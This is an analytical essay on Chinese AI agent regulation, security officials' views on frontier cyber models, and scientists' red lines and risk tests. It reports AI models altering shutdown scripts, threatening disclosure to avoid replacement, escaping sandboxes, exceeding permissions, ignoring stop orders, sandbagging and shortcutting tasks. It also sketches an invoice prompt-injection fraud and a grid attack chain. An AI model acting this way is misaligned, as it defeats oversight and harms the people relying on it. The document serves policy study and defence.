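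Boundaries are also hard to define in words. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, told the computing conference that agents work mainly through natural language, which is ambiguous. If a manager tells an agent to "pay the usual suppliers", it has to guess who they are. A list of approved bank accounts in the payment software removes much of this ambiguity. Item 6 will probably work best where companies turn authorisations into technical permissions.

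In item 2 the agencies call for tools that can detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, calls for developing better tools but does not say who must use them, so it is weaker than a duty on companies. In item 7 the agencies ask for built-in rules and behavioural guardrails, and for records that let others verify and trace an agent's actions in important settings. They suggest blockchain, a kind of shared record that is hard to alter later, as one option.

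Regulators should set rules for an agent according to where it is used and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses to allow. They can then require companies to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and ordinary office work, the agencies rely on companies' self-assessments, reports, platform rules and industry self-regulation. They also want outside testing services and a voluntary credit system that penalises companies for conduct such as hiding defects.

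On 4 November 2026, CAICT and companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba published a convention with eight voluntary measures, among them better security and protection of users' rights. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) presents it as a way to carry out the Opinions. The signatories promise to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, which is a fairly weak deterrent against breaking their commitments.

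### Where an agent can go wrong

The Opinions contain little technical detail about how agents fail. TC260 provides more in version 3.0 of its Framework, where it describes four kinds of agent risk.

The first risks concern an agent's identity and permissions. An attacker might steal an agent's login details or impersonate it, or its owner might give it more access than it needs. The agent, or someone posing as it, can then use tools and data that it should not be able to access.

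Planning can fail without an attacker, since an agent may misunderstand the user's intention or drift from the task when conditions change. An attacker can also replace the agent's goal, which TC260 calls goal hijacking (目标劫持).

Tools are another weak point because an agent depends on software that other people wrote. Attackers can take over a tool, tamper with it or corrupt the results it returns. Even a tool that hasn't been compromised can fail if it receives too many requests.

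Errors can persist when an agent stores them in memory. Agents keep a short-term record of the current task and often a long-term one as well. They may retain information they should have deleted, or remember things wrongly. Attackers can steal these memories or plant false ones, which the agent may act on weeks later.

TC260 devotes Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", to these problems. The Framework's general method is to grade risks and match safeguards to them. To apply it to an agent, the operator would first list everything the agent can access and change. The operator would then assess how much damage each permission could do if misused, remove the permissions the task does not require, and put checks on the rest. The operator would also have to monitor the agent and repeat the process whenever it gets a new tool or model.

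The AIIA's guide for OpenClaw-type agents follows similar reasoning. Its three principles are trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risk, and they apply from installation until the owner retires the agent. Owners can easily forget that last stage, which may leave an unused agent with a working password.

### Example: an agent that pays a hospital's invoices

Suppose a hospital installs an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with orders and deliveries, and pays them through the hospital's bank. The agencies have not sorted these decisions, so the hospital has to do it. One reasonable arrangement, with invented amounts, would be:

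| Decision | Who takes it | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with an order and a delivery | The agent | The documents and any differences |
| Pay a known supplier up to 20,000 yuan | The agent, within a daily total | The amount, the account and the permission used |
| Pay a larger sum or a new supplier | A clerk, after the agent prepares the payment | The agent's reasons and the clerk's name |
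| Change a supplier's bank details or the agent's own limits | The finance office alone | The old and new values and who changed them |

All the other rows depend on the last one, because a limit does not constrain an agent that can raise it. The bank should also enforce the limit, so that it still holds if the agent ignores its instructions.

The finance office can approve or refuse large payments before any money leaves, but it can only check small ones in the log afterwards. The limit on the daily total matters because without it, the agent could pay hundreds of small false invoices overnight while staying within its authorisation.

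Suppose a criminal sends an invoice with a hidden line of text stating that a regular supplier has changed banks and that the finance office has approved the new account. The agent treats this as an instruction and prepares a payment, which is a planning failure. It also saves the new account in its long-term memory, a memory failure that would send payments for the supplier's genuine invoices to the criminal as well.

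The four abilities in item 2 show what should happen next. Monitoring software detects that the account does not match the finance office's list. It intervenes by holding the payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number from the hospital's own records. If the agent tries another route, the hospital blocks it by cancelling its access to the bank. To recover, staff delete the false account from the agent's memory, check every payment since the invoice arrived and ask the bank to return any money sent to that account.

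Recovery is the least reliable of these steps. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a criminal may have emptied the account before the bank acts. Blocking must also not depend on the agent. A hospital, for example, needs a way to stop its agent other than instructing it to stop, because TC260 reports that some models have altered or disabled shutdown scripts.

The log should help the hospital find out what happened, but it can't prevent the fraud. Blockchain would make entries harder to alter later, but it would also preserve the record of a payment to the wrong account. A log also needs to show which agent acted. The standards authorities have published new national documents on connecting agents as technical guidance, and these cover identity codes and identity management (马, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*).

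An AI agent can't pay for a loss it causes. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's police ministry, told a computing conference that legal responsibility must fall on the people, organisations or platforms behind the agent. The agencies do not divide that responsibility among, for example, a hospital that uses an agent, the developer and the company that runs the service. They want user agreements to set out each side's rights and duties, so a hospital should read the agreement before it connects an agent to its bank.

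It is also unclear how strictly regulators would treat this agent, so a cautious hospital would ask its regulator first. Paying invoices looks like office work, for which the Opinions favour self-assessment. But the agencies name healthcare as a field for future mandatory standards, and a mistake could delay the delivery of medicines. Geopolitechs expects stricter requirements the closer an agent gets to sectors such as healthcare and finance.

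### Which dangers the Opinions cover

The security risks listed in item 8 are fairly conventional and include data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering, system flaws and loss of operational control. Elsewhere the agencies cover insecure plug-ins and other supply-chain weaknesses, and the use of agents for automated attacks, fraud and false information. They also warn against agents that make children or old people emotionally dependent. They want agents to respect "mainstream societal values", which extends content control to this new kind of product.

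Operational loss of control is narrower than the loss of control that worries many AI safety researchers. The hospital's agent is operationally out of control when it pays the wrong people, even if the bank can stop it within a minute. The Opinions do not deal with agents that copy themselves, deceive their testers or improve their own successors, and they do not mention help with biological or nuclear weapons. Because their strictest measures depend on where an agent works, the Opinions, like the Framework, leave a gap for models still in the laboratory.

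Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find stories of runaway agents unrealistic because they assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that, in practice, people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. This is a good argument about the hospital's agent, which does not control the bank that controls the money. It is weaker for an agent with broad access to the computers that enforce its limits, and TC260 has itself warned of models that take permissions without authorisation.

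A speaker at the computing conference proposed rules that would cover more of this gap. According to 李's summary, they would allow an AI system to plan, improve itself, use resources and call tools, but not to rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, expand its resources or widen its permissions. The agencies could adopt the ban on widening permissions almost as it stands, because item 6 already requires agents to stay within their authorisation. The rule on self-improvement would be harder to apply, because somebody would have to decide which changes to a model need human approval.

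### Did the Opinions become enforceable in July 2026?

The official text of the Opinions contains no effective date, fines or other penalties, and does not support some commentators' claim that the Opinions became enforceable in July 2026. In the closing part, the three agencies promise to coordinate their work, write supporting policies and monitor how agents develop. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "implementation guidelines", which fairly describes its rank.

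Item 11 comes closest to enforcement because it provides for registration, testing and recalls. But regulators must use these measures in accordance with existing laws, regulations and standards, and must first decide which uses to allow in each sector. If a company's agent leaks personal data, the authorities may well be able to punish the company, but they would do so under laws that already applied before May.

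The claim may come from confusion with other documents. TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026). The same tracker's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) shows that the committee was consulting on another guide on how agents interact from 29 July to 12 August. The tracker lists both under "cybersecurity regulation", although TC260's guides are not law.

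On 6 November, the MIIT issued a firmer rule in a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. Manufacturers must have the agents checked during the tests for a network access licence, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. They must also assess the risk of fraud, report major changes to the ministry and have the device tested again after such changes. Xinhua reports that updates need an expert assessment before they are sent to devices already in use. The ministry can enforce these requirements through its existing licensing system, but they apply to consumer devices, so an invoice agent on a hospital's server would not need such a licence.

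## The security authorities' position: foreign models and attacks on infrastructure

The rules for agents mainly concern failures of products used in China, while the Ministry of State Security focuses on who else has powerful AI and how they could use it against China. Its minister, Chen Yixin, set out this view in a signed article on 13 September 2026. The news site Caixin lists the article as *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, a title that calls for a security barrier around AI and for the technology's orderly development. The article appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework on 14 September, so the CAC may have planned the two texts as a pair.

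A minister's article has no legal force, but this one carries more weight than most essays in the official press because Chen runs one of the services that would act on it. In the opening, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry among major powers. Chen does not suggest there that China should slow down, treats innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline, and wants the state to mobilise resources nationwide to make China self-reliant.

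### Six risks, most of them with an adversary

By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Chen, an intelligence chief, puts politics first in a list of six risks, which fits the Party's idea of national security. Chen warns that "hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, and that this threatens the political system and its ideology.

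Chen next discusses cyberattacks, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On espionage, Chen says that foreign spy agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, and that careless Chinese users paste sensitive material into foreign chatbots. Chen also includes OpenClaw, known in China as the "lobster", among the espionage risks because outsiders could take over its permissions.

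Chen then accuses certain countries of holding back others' technology through entity lists, export controls, control of industry standards and closed-source products. The fifth risk is to society and includes biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and laws that lag behind the technology. The last risk is war. Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped combine intelligence, identify targets and make decisions, and concludes that AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

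Hostile actors cause the harm in most of these cases, though the passage on society is the main exception. The list does not include loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only two months earlier.

Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, had given reporters a rather different list of AI security risks on 1 September. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang grouped the models' new ability to find software flaws with "extreme" loss of control. Wang cited agents that had escaped their sandboxes during safety tests and attacked real production systems. The two officials largely agree on foreign pressure. Wang's list ends with "technological hegemony", which Wang says includes both false test reports that discredit other countries' models and the spread of foreign values through training data.

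The difference is probably partly due to their jobs. An intelligence service looks for an opponent, whereas a network regulator has to deal with a break-in even if nobody ordered it. But the ministry has also publicized such a case. On 17 September it released details of one that China News Service reported under a headline about AI that had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum".

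### From a software flaw to a power cut

In the passage on cyberattacks, Chen is concerned about critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind services such as electricity, transport and banking. According to Chen, some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, automatically link them into a path of attack and complete complex hacking tasks. Chen does not describe an attack on any particular target.

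Suppose an attacker wants to cut off a city's electricity. An AI model first searches the grid company's software and finds dozens of flaws, none of which would cause a power cut alone. One flaw, in a remote-login program, gets the attacker into the office network. Another gives the attacker administrator rights, and a third opens a way from the office network to the computers that control the switches. The model then writes the malicious code, tries the route and looks for another when something blocks it. Skilled teams could do this without AI, but they needed time and rare expertise. Chen claims that AI greatly reduces the skill and cost required, which would let many more attackers try.

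It also gives defenders less time. Wang told reporters that the new models undermine defences that rely on patching flaws. Patching works when operators repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. A grid company may have to test an update for weeks before it can safely install it. If a model finds a hundred more flaws in that time, an attacker can use them before the company has finished testing the first repair.

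The evidence supports part of this account. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public record by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The evidence at that time therefore supported Chen's point about turning flaws into weapons better than the point about discovering them. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that disclosures of flaws had reached record levels since June, but that attacks had not risen proportionately by mid-September.

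Stan and Martin both point out that Chen does not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. This limits what the article can prove. Chen's warning is about what an opponent could do, and security services, including Western ones, normally plan on that basis. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months.

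### The argument about access

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model so that they would have a head start in securing their own software. Chinese security officials have an obvious reason to ask which organisations get that head start.

Chen does not spell out the full argument, but it can be reconstructed in four steps:

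1. American companies have models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws.
2. Those companies decide who may use them.
3. Chinese operators of power grids, banks and railways cannot count on access, so they cannot check their systems with the best tools.
4. Anyone who does have access, perhaps including a foreign intelligence service, may therefore know of weaknesses in Chinese systems before the Chinese do.

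The third step is plausible but needs some qualification. When a selected partner repairs widely used software, Chinese organisations that install the update benefit too. Such repairs don't cover software that only Chinese organisations use, since foreign partners have little reason to examine it.

Some people in China have also got around the restrictions on access and done useful work with an American model. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude for what it called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". Martin reports that the group included two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that it found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. But a grid company can hardly base its defence on access that the supplier regards as misuse and will try to end.

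The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence for the argument. It suggests that safeguards that stop attackers can also hinder defenders. The Straits Times reports that the company found more tightly restricted American models less useful for investigating the intrusion and turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

### How China reacted to Mythos

In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, made the case more bluntly than Chen later did. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not safely leave in American hands alone. Zhou wanted China to have an equivalent. A national effort to build one would probably bring business to companies like 360, so Zhou has a commercial interest in this assessment of the threat, though it may still be right.

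*Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, describes security companies and leading state universities that were already building autonomous agents and training specialists in response. It refers to both defensive and offensive capabilities. Mallett's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) reported on 30 June that China had released a model that rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities, and that this worried the US government.

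If that comparison is right, China lacked a comparable tool for less than three months. That would have weakened the argument about access, at least for finding flaws, well before Chen published the article. It would also show why the argument appeals to Chinese developers, who can respond to a foreign threat by building tools they already wanted to build.

An essay in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* on 16 June, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, discussed AI in broader terms, calling it a "key variable" in national security that was redrawing the boundaries of the field. Wang's briefing and Chen's article in September then connected this general idea to specific capabilities of frontier models.

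### The guardrails that follow

Chen's measures mostly concern the state's capabilities. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to supervise AI security, more research on where AI is heading, work on chips and software, and faster legislation. Chen also wants open international rules and shared technology.

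China already reviews public AI services. A stricter review could reduce data leaks by keeping risky foreign products out of Chinese offices. But it wouldn't stop someone abroad from using a model to attack a Chinese power station, because the attacker doesn't need to launch a service in China.

#### Monitoring and emergency response

The supervision platform would monitor risks and give early warnings. For the power grid, it would be most useful for connecting incidents at different companies. One company may see only a strange login, but a platform that receives similar reports from five companies can warn the rest before the attacker reaches them. This depends on companies reporting quickly, even when the report embarrasses them.

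Chen's proposal fits a wider effort to include AI in emergency planning. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to Xinhua. A foreign attack would place different demands on emergency plans, such as TC260's 2025 guidelines, than a faulty chatbot would. The operator might have to disconnect equipment while keeping the power on, and officials would have to determine whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent acting on its own.

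China has also changed its Cybersecurity Law to cover AI. The revised law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new Article 20 on AI, according to 魏平's (2026) commentary *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”*. The second paragraph of Article 20 introduces what the commentary calls "using AI to govern AI risks", which brings AI tools into the defence of networks. This gives the case for defensive AI a legal basis, which Chen's article cannot provide.

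#### Domestic chips and software

Research on chips and software should make China less dependent on suppliers that a foreign government could order to stop selling. It could also reduce the risk of a backdoor in imported equipment. The supply-chain entry in version 3.0 of the Framework covers both concerns.

Domestic software isn't automatically harder to attack, though. A new Chinese operating system will have flaws too, and fewer people outside China will look for and report them. If the grid company replaces a foreign program with a domestic one, it gives up a supplier that may have access to the best models for finding flaws. The domestic supply policy therefore makes more sense if China also has good models for testing the replacements.

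Chen's call for legislation could matter more than the rest in the long run because it covers research and development as well as application and oversight. A law on research could apply to models still in the laboratory, which the Framework's grading largely leaves out, although it is unclear from a minister's request what legislators would put in such a law.

#### The safety benchmark of July 2026

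The MIIT began work on a state-led safety benchmark that same summer. Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts on 13 July to help build it, with applications due the next day. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform.

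The benchmark will score generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories. Testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. They will look for invented facts, data leaks and prompts that get a model past its safety limits (jailbreaks).

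The benchmark's contents suggest that it is not a response to Mythos, although it sounds like one. None of its six dimensions measures how well a model can break into a network. It covers 31 risks in five groups, as does China's 2025 standard for generative AI, so the centre probably adopted that list. If so, the benchmark will mainly check whether Chinese chatbots comply with existing rules. A good jailbreak test could still help security by showing how easily a criminal might get a Chinese model to assist with an attack. But a model could do well on every dimension and still be highly capable of hacking for a user with permission to use it that way.

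A benchmark for the danger Chen describes would need different tasks. Testers could have a model attack a copy of a company network and record how far it gets, how long it takes and how much help it needs. They could also have the model defend the network and measure how well it finds and repairs the same flaws. The results would help Chinese operators, but a security ministry might not want to publish them.

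### Does this view turn safety into a reason to race?

Critics can object that a policy built on foreign threats makes the danger worse. If Mythos is dangerous because it can attack infrastructure, a Chinese equivalent is a second dangerous model, and American officials will cite it as a reason to build a stronger one. Each side can call its own model defensive. Fear of the other side also encourages secrecy, because a government that admits a weakness or publishes a test may help its opponent.

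Chen's article gives this objection some support because, as Martin notes, it does not address the use of AI in China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting. Earlier in 2026, Martin's outlet, Recorded Future News, reported on leaked technical documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on the critical infrastructure of neighbouring countries. An American planner who read those reports could make much the same argument as Chen, with the countries reversed.

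Another criticism draws on Xi's speech in July, in which he said that countries should oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others. Chinese officials direct this at American technology controls, but it could equally apply to a Chinese programme that responds to every foreign advance by building a matching weapon.

The reply is that a country cannot defend its systems without the skill to find their flaws, because finding a flaw to repair it takes largely the same work as finding one to exploit it. This argument is strong where Chinese operators use a model to search their own systems, fix the flaws they find and report any in shared software, which would also help other countries.

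The argument is much weaker as a case for a deterrent, which Zhou's comparison with nuclear weapons implies. Deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which requires knowing who attacked. AI-driven attacks can come from a state, a few students or a runaway agent, and a victim may struggle to tell them apart. A stolen or leaked model can also be copied easily, unlike a warhead. Better defences would help against all these attackers, while the threat of a counterattack might restrain only the state.

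## The scientists' position: red lines and tests for catastrophic risk

The threat of a counterattack does not stop a runaway agent, and some Chinese scientists want to prevent developers from building one. They call for red lines, mostly with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started this series of meetings in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

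Some of their Chinese colleagues have close ties to the government. *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed an IDAIS statement in Beijing in March 2024, including Xue Lan, Fu Ying and leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the meeting. Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, gives the group some business experience. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has worked through another channel, the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises.

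Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, also warned that summer that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. These people are influential but few, and a statement with 24 signatories, several of them foreign, can't show how common the view is among Chinese researchers.

### Why limits would have to come before the capability

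A model that is good at deception could hide a dangerous ability during testing, and the laboratory could then release it. If the model can also copy itself, it may be running in several countries before anyone notices the harm. Shutting down the original would not solve the problem, and a new law would come too late. The risk is the same whatever the developer's nationality, so IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for countries to act together. It cites the Cold War, when cooperation between scientists and governments helped to avert a nuclear catastrophe.

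This argument is weaker for self-copying than for deception. A copy of a large model needs expensive chips, and their owner pays for the electricity and can check what they are running. Deception is harder to deal with because developers who can't trust their tests don't know whether a model has crossed a red line.

IDAIS therefore wants methods to measure each red line before there is a meaningful risk that a model will cross it. It also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should use experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines.

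This standard is very demanding, because testers who fail to get a dangerous ability out of a model may not have tried hard enough. Taken literally, the standard could block most releases of frontier models, including Chinese ones. A more lenient reading would accept good test results as proof, but a model could get those results by deceiving its testers.

### The five red lines

The Beijing statement contains five red lines, and IDAIS said that it would add more at later meetings:

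1. Self-copying and self-improvement. An AI system must not have the ability to duplicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This also rules out a model that builds new systems as capable as itself without permission.
2. Power-seeking. No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly. An agent that gives itself administrator rights it doesn't need would probably break this rule.
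3. Help with weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross the other red lines.

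The rule against deception protects the tests for all the other rules. It doesn't cover every lie, so a chatbot that flatters its users would not break it.

For copying, cyberattacks and deception, a model crosses the line if it has the ability, even if it never uses it. On a strict reading, the scientists' position could therefore forbid a model like Claude Mythos, however careful its users are. It could also forbid the Chinese equivalent that Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 wants as a response to Mythos.

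Most of the rules also contain a word that is open to interpretation, such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". The rule on copying is clearer, since a person either approved the copy or did not. But the same rule allows self-improvement that people approve and assist. A company could hand most of its research to AI under human supervision without breaking the rule, and its AI systems could keep helping to build better ones for a long time.

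AI systems are no longer far from crossing some of these limits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and affected real systems. That incident may have fallen short of the red line on cyberattacks only because the loss was too small. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites this incident and an Anthropic experiment, set in fictional companies, in which models from several developers threatened to disclose sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down.

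### Enforcement and the later statements

The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would keep their access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met common standards. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

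The condition on market access is the most forceful of these proposals, and probably the one the Chinese government would be least willing to accept. It would cut a country off from trade if others judged its AI rules inadequate, and Chinese officials already complain that foreign governments use security as a pretext for technology controls.

The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement, and Yao and Xue both took part. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes emergency preparedness as one of the participants' three main proposals. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* gives national authorities a larger role. Developers would have to show their own government that a system will not cross the red lines, while an international body could set standards and verify that countries enforce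 them. This suits China better than a purely foreign audit, because a Chinese company would first answer to a Chinese regulator.

In July 2025 Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus" alongside the World AI Conference. They repeated the call for red lines and asked for research into AI that is safe by design, with safety built in from the start instead of filters added later. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had also signed the Beijing statement, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the conference.

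The London statement of 19 April 2026 is about more immediate dangers. Its signatories, who include Yao and Zhang, warned that on current trends non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked states to recognise the common threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve testing. The statement includes loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

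Anthropic restricted access to Mythos that month, which may help explain the emphasis on hacking. The change also makes the scientists' case easier for governments to accept. China and the United States both fear criminals and terrorists with powerful hacking tools, whereas a ban on self-improving AI would restrict their own companies.

### How the Shanghai framework tests for danger

Red lines are of little use to engineers who don't know how to test whether a model has crossed them. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI tried to solve this problem with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers. They published the first version in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026.

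In this framework a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list the areas for which version 2.0 sets red lines:

- cyberattacks
- biological threats
- chemical threats
- large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation
- loss of control

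The yellow line comes from the paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), whose title refers to the diagonal on a graph where safety and capability rise together. The paper presents the yellow line as an addition to existing company policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the line need only basic tests, while models above it need stricter checks and safeguards. The yellow line is a sensible way to measure an ability that no model has yet, because testers can look for the skills that an AI-run attack on a power grid would need before such an attack is possible.

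For cyberattacks, a tester might check whether a model can find a flaw, then write a program to exploit it, and finally attack a simulated network from start to finish. The tester would also ask who might misuse the model and where people will run it. The Shanghai AI Lab's first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), calls these considerations enabling capability, threat source and deployment environment.

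The result puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use with continuous monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, its deployment or both.

In their companion guide for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society can withstand an attack and recover from it. They recommend an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. A model crosses the threshold when the danger it creates exceeds what the society can absorb.

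This is realistic, since a hacking tool does less damage where companies fix their software quickly. But it means the same model could be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another, whereas the Beijing statement sets limits for every AI system everywhere. A developer under commercial pressure could also overestimate society's defences. TC260's risk grades leave similar room for disagreement.

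### What the tests found

The July 2025 report covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. All the recent frontier models that the laboratory tested were in the green or yellow zone, meaning that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

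The February 2026 update covers five of these areas and has no new tests for biological and chemical risks or for collusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) selected 13 models, eight of them Chinese. The Chinese models included Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.AI's GLM-4.7 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the others included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The smallest model had 27 billion parameters and Kimi K2 had a trillion.

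#### Cyberattacks

Some of the cyber tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult tasks but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (figuring out how a finished program works). They often succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes.

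The researchers also expanded PACEbench, their test of complete attacks, to 32 simulated environments. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that none of the seven frontier models tested on an earlier version got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and that the researchers did not yet see a significant real-world threat.

That conclusion soon became outdated. Liu and colleagues closed their evaluation on 31 January, less than three months before Mythos appeared. By autumn 2026 the World Internet Conference's experts could cite frontier models that had carried out multi-step attacks by themselves on test networks without active defenders. A yellow line gives an early warning only if testers check it more often than models improve, and a yearly report is too slow.

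#### Persuasion and deception

The persuasion tests measured how far one model could change another's opinions in conversation. Newer reasoning models were much better at this than earlier ones. Special training made models harder to persuade, reducing the shift in opinion by up to 62.36% without making them less capable in general. This is useful where agents negotiate with one another, but it does not protect a person from a persuasive model.

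To study deception, the researchers added bad data to a model's training. A share of 1 to 5% was enough to make the model dishonest in unrelated areas, and reducing the share improved honesty only slightly. A developer who removes most of the bad data may therefore still end up with a dishonest model.

The framework's tests also look for sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance in tests that TC260 describes.

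#### Agents that change themselves

Under the heading of uncontrolled AI research, Liu and colleagues examined what happens when agents build up their own memories and tools. Some agents learned to take shortcuts that earned a high score without doing the task properly, or to reuse unsafe tools. Reminding the agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. This is a modest form of self-improvement, but it suggests that an agent can become less safe after its developer has finished testing it.

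The researchers also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe. The self-replication test required a model to install a working copy of itself on another machine without supervision. In a new version of the test, the model also faced repeated threats of termination.

#### Tracking risk over time

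Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that should catch changes sooner than a yearly report. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers an early round of results, reports that the highest risk scores rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at a low risk level throughout. Risk scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early and later fell in some areas. The scores evidently take safeguards into account, because otherwise some of the most capable models would not have scored so low.

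Later rounds were more worrying. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported, again in a headline, that risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate set of tests from Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In simulated operating systems and databases, some models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop. TC260 added these behaviours to its list of risks a few months later, so regulators and scientists were by then looking at much the same evidence.

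### China's AI safety institute

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Britain and the United States had set up government institutes to test frontier models, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing bodies, with an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Its Chinese name translates roughly as "research network for AI development and safety", which puts development before safety, unlike the English name.

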